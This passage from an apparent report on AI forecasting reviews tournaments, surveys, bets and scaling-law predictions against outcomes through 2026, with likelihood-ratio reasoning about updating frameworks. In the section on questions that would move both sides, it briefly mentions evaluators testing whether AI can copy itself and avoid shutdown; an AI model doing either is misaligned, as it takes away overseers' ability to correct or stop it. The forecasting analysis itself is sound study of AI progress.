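2. Tabulate signed errors for every forecast, including the ones nobody noticed. In units of the stated spread, the exam errors are +1.9, +1.4, +1.7 and +1.2. The chip errors are +0.3 and −0.5, and those for firms are −0.8 and +0.2. Outcome bias is a reason to look at the whole list, though the benefit of doing so is a judgement.

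3. Group the errors by cause, using groups written down with the forecasts. Here only the exams went wrong, by 1.55 on average. This step rests on statistics and judgement, and no experiment has tested it on forecasters.

4. Check the questions, applying the same standard to hits and misses. If the group discards an exam because its questions leaked, it must also check the exams it forecast well. Tetlock's finding about near misses shows the need for this, but the procedure is a judgement.

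5. List the possible repairs, including no change at all, and give them probabilities that add up to 1. The group considers a lucky year, efficiency that doubles every 6 months instead of 12, and leaked questions. The scenario experiments support the limit on the total.

6. Make each repair forecast something not yet known. Faster efficiency growth, for example, implies that separate measurements will show a fourfold gain per year. This step is a judgement, based on Lakatos's argument about repairs.

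7. Have a rival state its odds. The group had put the correlation between exam errors at 0.8, which gives an average error above 1.5 a chance of about 5%. A rival group had given it 20%, so confidence in the framework should fall from 80% to 50%. The experiments on real dissent support using a genuine opponent, but nobody in them was forecasting. If the group reports 75% instead, it has moved 17% of the required distance, about as far as Tetlock's hedgehogs.

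## Surveys, tournaments and bets on AI progress

Several groups of AI forecasters wrote down probabilities before anyone knew the outcomes, so others can check them. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts in the risks concerned answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the 38 questions that had outcomes by mid-2025.

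Participants underestimated AI progress. Besides MATH, they forecast scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts. They also forecast when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

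| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening was about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities. But all four needed better language models, and if this shared cause linked them as tightly as possible, the chance was 2.3%, the lowest probability the superforecasters gave any of the four. The true figure is probably nearer 2.3%, which is still a bad miss. By the domain experts' probabilities, the chance was one in 500 if the outcomes were independent and 8.6% if they were linked as tightly as possible, and an 8.6% event could easily be bad luck. The likelihood ratio in favour of the experts over the superforecasters is 65 with independent outcomes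 and 3.7 with linked ones.

### People, base rates or a picture of AI

These misses could be evidence against the forecasters, their reliance on base rates (how often similar things happened in the past), or their view of AI.

There is little evidence that the forecasters themselves were to blame. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, and both groups did much better than a sample of the educated public. Neither group is always worse on AI. In Steinhardt's contests, experts at first underestimated progress by even more than the professional forecasters did, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

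The participants expected too little progress on AI but too much on clean energy. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, partly because of base rates. Their caution made their forecasts less accurate than the experts' on AI but more accurate on energy. If the participants generally expected too little change, their forecasts would have been too slow in both fields.

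Simple rules also did well. Individual forecasters failed to beat the rule that nothing changes or the rule that the current trend continues. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule. This is weaker evidence for extrapolating trends than it seems, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

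The remaining possible explanation is how both groups pictured AI. They missed in the same direction on all four AI results, as one would expect if both believed language models would improve slowly. We can't tell from the tournament whether that belief was a core claim or only a parameter, because it includes no forecasts made after participants saw their errors.

Accuracy on the 38 questions also can't show who is right about the distant future, because it had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that tournaments are poorly suited to such questions, because feedback is slow and good short-run stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find. A superforecaster who underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark has good reason to expect faster progress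 on tests, but much less reason to adopt the experts' estimates of extinction risk.

### Right about benchmarks, wrong about revenue

Another group forecast AI test scores almost perfectly. Around the end of 2024, 421 people gave the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, their forecasts of where AI would stand at the end of 2025. They were mostly early in their careers and expected fast progress. Half thought that machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group, helped analyse the results.

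| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Errors in both directions like these are no reason to change a framework. The table slightly overstates the forecasters' skill. OpenAI announced its o3 model soon after the survey opened, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, and people who answered late could take that into account.

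The group did worse on revenue. It expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the maker of Grok, to have a combined annualised revenue (December's revenue times twelve) of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave forecasters a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an old number for OpenAI. The true figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold, which from the true starting point gives $21.8 billion. The bad starting figure therefore explains $5.8 billion of the $14.4 billion miss. The other $8.6 billion came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

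The forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third, also expected far too little revenue, about $17 billion. Unlike the group's forecasts, Cotra's were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Cotra notes that this is the opposite of the conventional wisdom, which holds that people underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate how useful AI will be in practice.

The group also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did. It gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the biological and chemical risks of its models from medium to high, which OpenAI did. A similar question about persuasion had no answer because OpenAI stopped rating that risk.

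*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that people with good records on AI earned them mostly by taking steady exponential trends in technical progress seriously, and did worse on politics and culture. A framework can therefore be reliable within a limited field, and misses outside that field should first reduce confidence in how widely it applies, and only then in its core claims.

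Even the good benchmark forecasts did not settle the larger dispute over when human-level AI will arrive. People who expected it by 2030 forecast benchmarks about as accurately as people who expected it later. Someone can forecast rapid gains on tests and still think human-level AI is decades away, because they doubt that tests measure the abilities that matter. If two frameworks give the same forecast, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the outcome doesn't favor either one.

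### An expert panel overtaken by events

The Forecasting Research Institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has regularly surveyed computer scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the AI industry and superforecasters since mid-2025. The panel has 339 experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of their forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies predict.

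*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, October 2026) compares such forecasts with what happened. Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the panel, had expected faster progress than most of its members.

| Quantity, forecast for the end of 2026 | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
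| LiveCodeBench Pro score (hard programming problems) | Median expert: 14%; Todd: 23% | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Median expert: 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours in early May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The FrontierMath miss is hard to excuse as an unforeseeable shock, because a group with a rival view had already published a better forecast. The AI Digest group forecast 40% for the end of 2025, at least half a year before Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026.

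On the programming question, the panel answered in November and December 2025, and the median expert expected 33% only by 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges. A reader pointed out there that the set had only 15 problems, so the score meant five correct answers. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about one time in 20, and a lucky score is more likely because the question counts the best result by any model. Luck may therefore have contributed to the 33%, but it can't plausibly explain a score of 53%.

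Todd's review has its own bias, because it came before the forecast dates. In October 2026, a forecast of 32% for December was clearly too low, but nobody could yet show that a high forecast was too high. Questions about the year of an event, such as the first olympiad gold, have the same defect, because they can be answered early only if the event happens early. Reviews like this will find more forecasts that were too slow than too fast, even if forecasters are unbiased. The AI Digest survey avoided the problem by asking about a single closing date, and its benchmark errors went both ways. Still, the bias is much too small to explain the gap between 32% and 94%.

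Todd finds that AI company leaders, by contrast, were slightly too optimistic, and that events they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

#### The Millennium Prize

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution of each of seven mathematical problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve another or substantially help to by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. AI researchers had been more doubtful in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 of them, which Todd cites. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054, which implies a chance of about 4% by September 2026 if the chance is the same every year.

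That month OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI and the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge dispute who deserves the credit, but both sides relied on AI models. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* raised another doubt, because the proof depends on an outside force acting on the fluid, which the wording of the prize allows but many experts had left out of the problem. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that needs no such force, as the mathematician Terence Tao reported.

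A forecaster who gave a low probability for 2027 will probably still score well, because the panel's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute agrees, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he noticed this rule and put 2027 at 2%, 2030 at 40% and 2040 at 80%. The 2027 forecasts therefore reflect beliefs about prize rules as well as mathematics. The 2030 forecasts are a better test because they leave time for the wait.

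Panellists also wrote down their reasons, which helps show where the forecasts went wrong. Some who gave low probabilities argued from the base rate of one solution in 25 years, a sensible starting estimate that they should have updated as evidence about AI came in. Others argued that language models could not do this kind of creative work and that AI would need new architectures. OpenAI's internal model is a language model, so its proof is strong evidence against this argument. People who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Mayland said that his judgment of how seriously to take Hassabis influenced his forecast more than anything else.

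### Halfway between two trends

Todd says many forecasts, including his own, were too slow because nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster AI progress that began in 2024 would last. He often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one.

Suppose a forecaster thinks an old trend and a new trend are equally likely to hold. The old trend leads to a test score of 30 by the end of the year and the new one to 50, each with a standard deviation of 5. If the forecaster publishes a median of 40 with a standard deviation of 5, the forecast will probably miss by about two standard deviations, because the score will probably land near 30 or 50. A forecast that matched this belief would put half the probability around each value and very little near 40. The forecaster's belief about AI may have been reasonable even though the published forecast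 had the wrong shape.

A forecaster who does this for ten tests will miss ten times in the same direction because of one doubt, so the ten misses count as about one independent miss. But the first clear result should end the doubt. In the example, a score of 50 is about 3,000 times as probable under the new trend as under the old. Forecasting halfway between the two trends was defensible in early 2025, but someone still doing it a year later was ignoring the evidence.

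Todd's second mistake was to treat an exponential trend as a straight line. On a steady exponential trend, going from 2% to 4% is the same amount of progress as going from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. A forecaster who expects 10% to become only 12% is adding percentage points instead of doubling. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports better forecasts since then. One of them, that AI would complete six-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, seemed on track in October. The corrected approach therefore passes the test of predicting something new, though this is Todd's own assessment.

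#### How far the panel has moved

In spring 2026 the panel answered again a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The average expert moved from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The superforecasters started lower and moved about twice as far, which makes sense if their first estimate was further off, but nobody can check before 2040 whether the moves were the right size.

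Near-term forecasts can be checked sooner. The panel's survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When it opened, the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time was one that takes a human expert 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May the evaluator METR added a new Anthropic model to its measurements, and the record rose to 3.1 hours. Part of the growth the panel forecast had probably happened before METR measured it, so the miss reflects an outdated starting point as well as a forecast of growth that was too slow.

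In the same survey, the median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The survey defined it as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all desk work, for at most five times the cost of human labour.

The panel's median doesn't show how much its experts disagree. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. On the Millennium Prize question, the most optimistic quarter of experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and the most pessimistic quarter gave 10% or less. The experts therefore hold several frameworks, and a miss by the median is much stronger evidence against some of them than against others.

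### The "rapid progress" question

One of the panel's headline results came from a badly worded question. The organisers described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI up to 2030, and first reported that the average expert gave the rapid one a 23% chance. The question had asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. The forum writer titotal showed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that this percentage is not the same as the scenario's probability.

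Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share choosing "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. That is the best answer under the organisers' scoring, which penalised squared errors. If they had penalised absolute errors, the best answer would have been 20%.

The reverse calculation is more worrying. An expert with the same view of the panel who answered 23% to the question as worded would give rapid progress a probability of only about 4%. An expert who misread the question and simply gave their probability of rapid progress would mean 23%. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it, and nobody knows how many others did.

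The organisers corrected the wording in their report. They defended the question because it can be scored in 2030, even if people still disagree then about whether progress was rapid. Ezra Karger, who leads the work, added that the error affected none of the main findings. Both points are fair, but if 80% of the panel chooses "rapid" in 2030, the average forecast of 23% will look like a large shared miss, and no one will be able to tell whether the experts were wrong about AI, were wrong about their colleagues or misread the question. titotal suggests also asking for the plain probability of each scenario, and then for how the panel would be expected to vote if that scenario happened.

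Another critic complained that even the slow scenario was ambitious, since it included household robots that make coffee and unload dishwashers. Forecasters who expected less progress had no scenario that matched their view.

### The bet on olympiad gold

A bet can avoid some of these problems if both sides agree on the question and state their odds first. In late 2021, two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, were debating whether AI would advance gradually, as Christiano thought, or in abrupt jumps, as Yudkowsky thought. They wanted a test that would be possible within a few years and chose the olympiad. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI system would be able to win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%.

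AI reached the gold standard in the last of those years, so Yudkowsky won. The likelihood ratio was 16/8, or about 2, in his favour. A reader who had trusted the two men equally should now put 67% on Yudkowsky's view, and a reader who had been 80% confident in Christiano's view should still put 67% on it. If AI had failed, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or 1.1, in Christiano's favour, and the first reader's confidence in Christiano's view would have risen only from 50% to 52%. Both men expected AI to fail, so readers were likely to learn almost nothing from the bet. An undecided reader would need five independent results with a ratio of 2 to get above 95%.

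The olympiad result also bears only loosely on what Yudkowsky and Christiano were arguing about. Someone who believes that AI advances gradually can set the speed too low, and correcting that parameter leaves the core claim intact. Christiano had also given a 4% chance that AI would solve the contest's hardest problem. Cotra points out that the systems that reached gold in 2025 all failed the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest. The gold result counts more heavily against the tournament's superforecasters, who had given it a 2.3% chance. The likelihood ratio between Yudkowsky's forecast and theirs is 7.

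### Questions that would move both sides

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for the project behind its report *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. For eight weeks they read, argued and searched for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. At the start, the median worried participant saw a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse without recovery, and the median sceptic saw 0.1%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Some of the worried participants who had changed their estimates credited new public attention to AI rather than the sceptics' arguments.

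One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would discover that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

Good questions are rare partly because a question can narrow the gap between two sides' beliefs, on average, only if they expect different answers. A consistent person's belief today equals the average of the beliefs they expect to hold after learning the answer. If both sides give each answer the same probability, the average gap afterwards must therefore be at least as large as it is now. Christiano and Yudkowsky did expect slightly different answers, but people who disagree about 2100 may expect much the same by 2030. In this project, both groups thought that AI would almost certainly surpass humans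 in most economically important work by 2100. They differed on what would follow, and their median dates for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future were 2045 and 2450.

The two sides also wanted different evidence. The worried participants cared most about progress in making AI follow human intentions, while the sceptics cared about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Neither side expected near-term economic effects or most gains in AI ability to change its mind much, so by their own account the benchmark misses of 2025 and 2026 should have changed their views on catastrophic risk very little.

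Both groups expected to learn a lot from whether their peers had changed their minds by 2030. That would be useful evidence if the peers had learned something new, but it would count the same evidence twice if they had only been following each other. The project also did not measure how its questions were related, so nobody knows how much several answers together would change either group's views.

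## Predictions about scaling and the measured pace of progress

Many of the forecasts that missed in 2025 and 2026 depended on a view about scaling, the idea that larger training runs produce better AI models in a predictable way. Critics have twice predicted that scaling was about to stop working. Since early 2026, one measure of progress has instead sped up far more than scaling laws would suggest.

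### The law and its side assumptions

A language model is first trained to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss, which some researchers call log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example of "I really like" followed by "chocolate", where the loss is calculated from the probability the model gave to "chocolate". A loss of 0.99 means a typical probability of 37% for the right token, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

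In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, that loss falls as a power of the computing power, the data and the size of the model. For computing power C:

L = a × C^(−α)

They estimated α at about 0.05, so ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 0.89. From a loss of 1.00, three tenfold increases give 0.89, 0.79 and 0.71. The law therefore implies that loss falls by less each year, even if computing power grows at a steady exponential rate. Later versions add a floor below which loss can't fall, because text is partly unpredictable.

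The core claim is that this relation is smooth and lasting. A forecast about AI also needs three side assumptions.

- The training recipe stays fixed. In practice it keeps improving. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on, and that a smaller model with more text did better for the same computing power. The law for any one recipe survived, but its numbers changed.
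- There is enough data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data had the same effect as 12 times the computing power, and better recipes the same effect as 3.7 times.
- Lower loss brings useful ability. The law doesn't say which abilities appear at which loss, and Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, when OpenAI published its losses, that nobody had predicted it.

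### Two predictions of a wall

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in the magazine Nautilus that deep learning, the use of large neural networks, was "hitting a wall". Marcus's best argument was that loss measures how well a model predicts words, which is not the same as understanding them, and that larger models were already doing poorly on truthfulness and reasoning. Marcus also pointed out that scaling laws are observed regularities that could stop holding.

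A year later OpenAI released GPT-4. Its loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code was about 0.91, against 0.99 for GPT-3.5, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a score of 126 and a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 a score of 113. Both comparisons are hard to reconcile with a wall in 2022. But Marcus had not named a date or a score, so nobody can say exactly how large the miss was. One of his later judgements is easier to check. Todd recounts that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast the kind of progress in mathematics that AI made the following year, and that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

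The second wave, in November 2024, was more serious because it came from inside the industry. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had done much to promote scaling, said that pretraining as people knew it would end because there is only one internet to train on.

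These reports were partly right. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads them as nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a much larger model released in February 2025. Its loss was about as low as that of GPT-5.5 a year later, so scaling up did lower the loss. But GPT-4.5 scored 138 on Epoch AI's index, while o1, a reasoning model from two months earlier, scored 143. Reasoning models work through a problem in many steps before answering, a skill they learn mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards correct answers. This training was a cheaper way to gain ability than a larger pretraining run.

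A forecaster who said in late 2024 that the loss of OpenAI's main models would hardly improve during 2025 would have been right, but would have been badly wrong to infer that the models' abilities would stall.

### Rescued or replaced?

Reinforcement learning barely changes loss, so it neither helps nor hurts the claim that loss follows a power law. It did break the assumption that lower loss is the main route to ability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, yet scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that open-weight models' scores at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as their best scores did (range 35% to 75%). Roughly half of the progress therefore came from something other than pretraining, though Ivanov doubts that the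 figure carries over to the leading companies.

Reinforcement learning repaired the broader claim that more computing power brings more ability, and the repair led to new predictions. In March 2025 Todd argued that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better tools for agents would all keep working through 2028. So far they have. But when a framework has four sources of progress, the success of one can hide the failure of another, so a supporter would need to say in advance how much each should contribute.

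The prediction that pretraining had stopped yielding gains has now failed too. OpenAI's loss fell again from GPT-5.3 onwards. But the evidence is a chart of loss by date, which can't show whether the power law held, because the law relates loss to computing power. Raschka takes the chart as proof that pretraining has not plateaued, but would still like to see loss plotted against computing power.

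### Faster since 2024

Epoch AI's index rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. To check whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability, using data up to a certain date, and tested how well each curve predicted later data. On three of the four measures, a single straight line did worse than two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models started with a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

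Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems where a model gets five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Anyone who extended the pre-2024 trend to forecast benchmarks in those fields was therefore likely to guess too low on all of them for the same reason, while forecasts about other work may have been fine.

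### The sudden drop in loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's pretraining losses to persuade developers to use them as a common measure for safety rules. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

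Loss fell over the whole period from 0.99 to the 0.76 that OpenAI reports for a model that produced major results in mathematics. With a fixed recipe and Kaplan's exponent of 0.05, that would take about 200 times more computing power over four years, or nearly four times more each year. Epoch AI had found that the largest training runs were growing by four to five times a year. Taken alone, the fall of 0.156 from GPT-4's level looks like a break in the law, because it would take about 40 times more computing power in one year. But the earlier fall of 0.022 would have taken only 1.6 times more, far less than companies were adding. These figures are rough because the exponent comes from web text, not code, but they suggest that loss was higher than the law predicts for three years and then caught up.

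gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers that explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, its president, described the model that came out around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once, and the company could then use computing power it had accumulated in the meantime. In that case the drop is a location shift, and the old pace should return once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

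Anthropic's losses, which Kaplan (2026) published on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, give some support to this view. According to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR finds that these losses also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly, perhaps because they had not been flat before. Techkoll also reports that METR estimates the speed-up at OpenAI at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own shows a matching break in 2026, which again suggests that loss and ability can move separately.

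Measurement problems may explain part of the flat stretch. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. The newer tokens are longer on average and so harder to predict, which would make the newer models' loss look too high if OpenAI didn't correct for the change. Mowshowitz mentions this worry, and also that OpenAI's sample of code is small. But the tokens changed in 2024, so that change can't explain the drop that began in 2026.

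### METR's visit to Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI is speeding up AI research itself. METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

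Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The choice of method matters as much here as the noise in the data, but the confidence interval covers only the noise.

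*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR guessed AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR did not rule out faster growth in computing power for experiments. A company has good reason to give its researchers more computing power as they become more productive, and according to one model, doubling the usual growth rate would by itself speed up progress 1.24 times. Tadepalli also doubts how much AI helps. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated gains as high as 12 times, but the median OpenAI researcher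 would give up only 30% of the team's computing power to keep the latest AI, which implies a gain of about 1.3 times.

nostalgebraist, who writes on LessWrong, has a simpler explanation, set out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that dates from 2024. OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024 and Anthropic's about twofold in late 2025, and neither company has sped up twice. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused both, METR measured a change that reached Anthropic a year late, and AI's help with research is not needed to explain it. This seems at least as plausible as METR's account, and it would lead one to expect a steady pace from here, where METR's explanation allows for further acceleration.

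### One graph, three readings

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's scores in several ways. One version has a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. Another follows only the Opus family, whose recent slope is even steeper than that of Mythos. dprkay adds that the whole pattern might be noise.

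To see why the choice matters, consider an invented capability index that rises by 10 points a year and stands at 150 in January. It should reach 155 by July, but the best model scores 165.

| Reading | Best score next January | Score of a new model of the older, smaller size |
|---|---|---|
| A single jump, from a method that helps every model | 170 | About 170 |
| A steeper slope, from faster research | 180 | About 180 |
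| A new family of larger models, with no change in method | 170 | About 160 |

The graph in July fits all three readings. By October, the steeper slope would put the best score 5 points higher than the other two readings would. Epoch AI's published 90% ranges for recent top models extend about 3 points either way, so the evidence would be suggestive in October and fairly clear in January. Distinguishing a jump from a new family also requires the scores of smaller models and the computing power used to train each model. Dates matter too, because a company may finish a model months before releasing it.

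Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Falling to that range from 0.76 would take about five months at the new rate and more than three years at the old one, so the next few models should be enough to test his forecast about loss. His forecast about capabilities is harder to test because he doesn't say which ones he expects.

### Misses on the favourable side

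Faster progress is a miss for a scaling framework that gave it a low probability, even though supporters of scaling are likely to treat it as a success. It should lower their confidence in the framework as much as an equally improbable slowdown would, unless rival frameworks gave it an even lower probability. The table gives invented probabilities for three frameworks and two possible surprises.

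| Framework | Confidence before | Probability of a sevenfold speed-up in loss | Confidence after a speed-up | Probability of a two-year stall | Confidence after a stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady scaling | 50% | 5% | 29% | 5% | 14% |
| Scaling is ending | 30% | 0.5% | 2% | 50% | 81% |
| AI speeds up its own research | 20% | 30% | 69% | 5% | 5% |

Under steady scaling, a stall and a speed-up each have a 5% probability, and either would make steady scaling less likely. The stall would do so more only because the theory that scaling is ending started with more support than the theory that AI is accelerating research, and predicted the stall more strongly than the acceleration theory predicted the speed-up. After a speed-up, steady scaling becomes more likely relative to the theory that scaling is ending, but falls behind the acceleration theory. People who compare only the first two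 would count the speed-up as support for steady scaling and miss that it favours the acceleration theory more.

The result also depends on the years before the speed-up. A supporter of steady scaling who believed that OpenAI had a backlog would have expected it to catch up rapidly. If that belief raises the probability of the speed-up under steady scaling from 5% to 20%, confidence in steady scaling rises to 62% instead of falling to 29%. But the backlog needs its own evidence, such as the size of OpenAI's training runs in 2024 and 2025, and the supporter must also expect a slower pace once OpenAI has caught up.

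Tadepalli complains that people's updates are "suspiciously asymmetric", with many alarmed by METR's report. Google DeepMind's models caught up with its rivals' models in late 2026, although Tadepalli and others had assumed that better internal models would keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. This is some evidence against the idea that AI's help with research now determines who leads, and a forecaster who moved towards that idea after METR's report should move part of the way back.

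## AI timeline models checked against events

To get from a scaling law to a date for human-level AI, a forecaster also has to estimate how much computing power such a system needs and when a developer will have that much. Ajeya Cotra estimated both in a 2020 report, usually called Biological Anchors, for the funder Open Philanthropy. Enough time has passed to check the report's inputs, but not the date it forecast.

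### Biological Anchors

The model has three steps.

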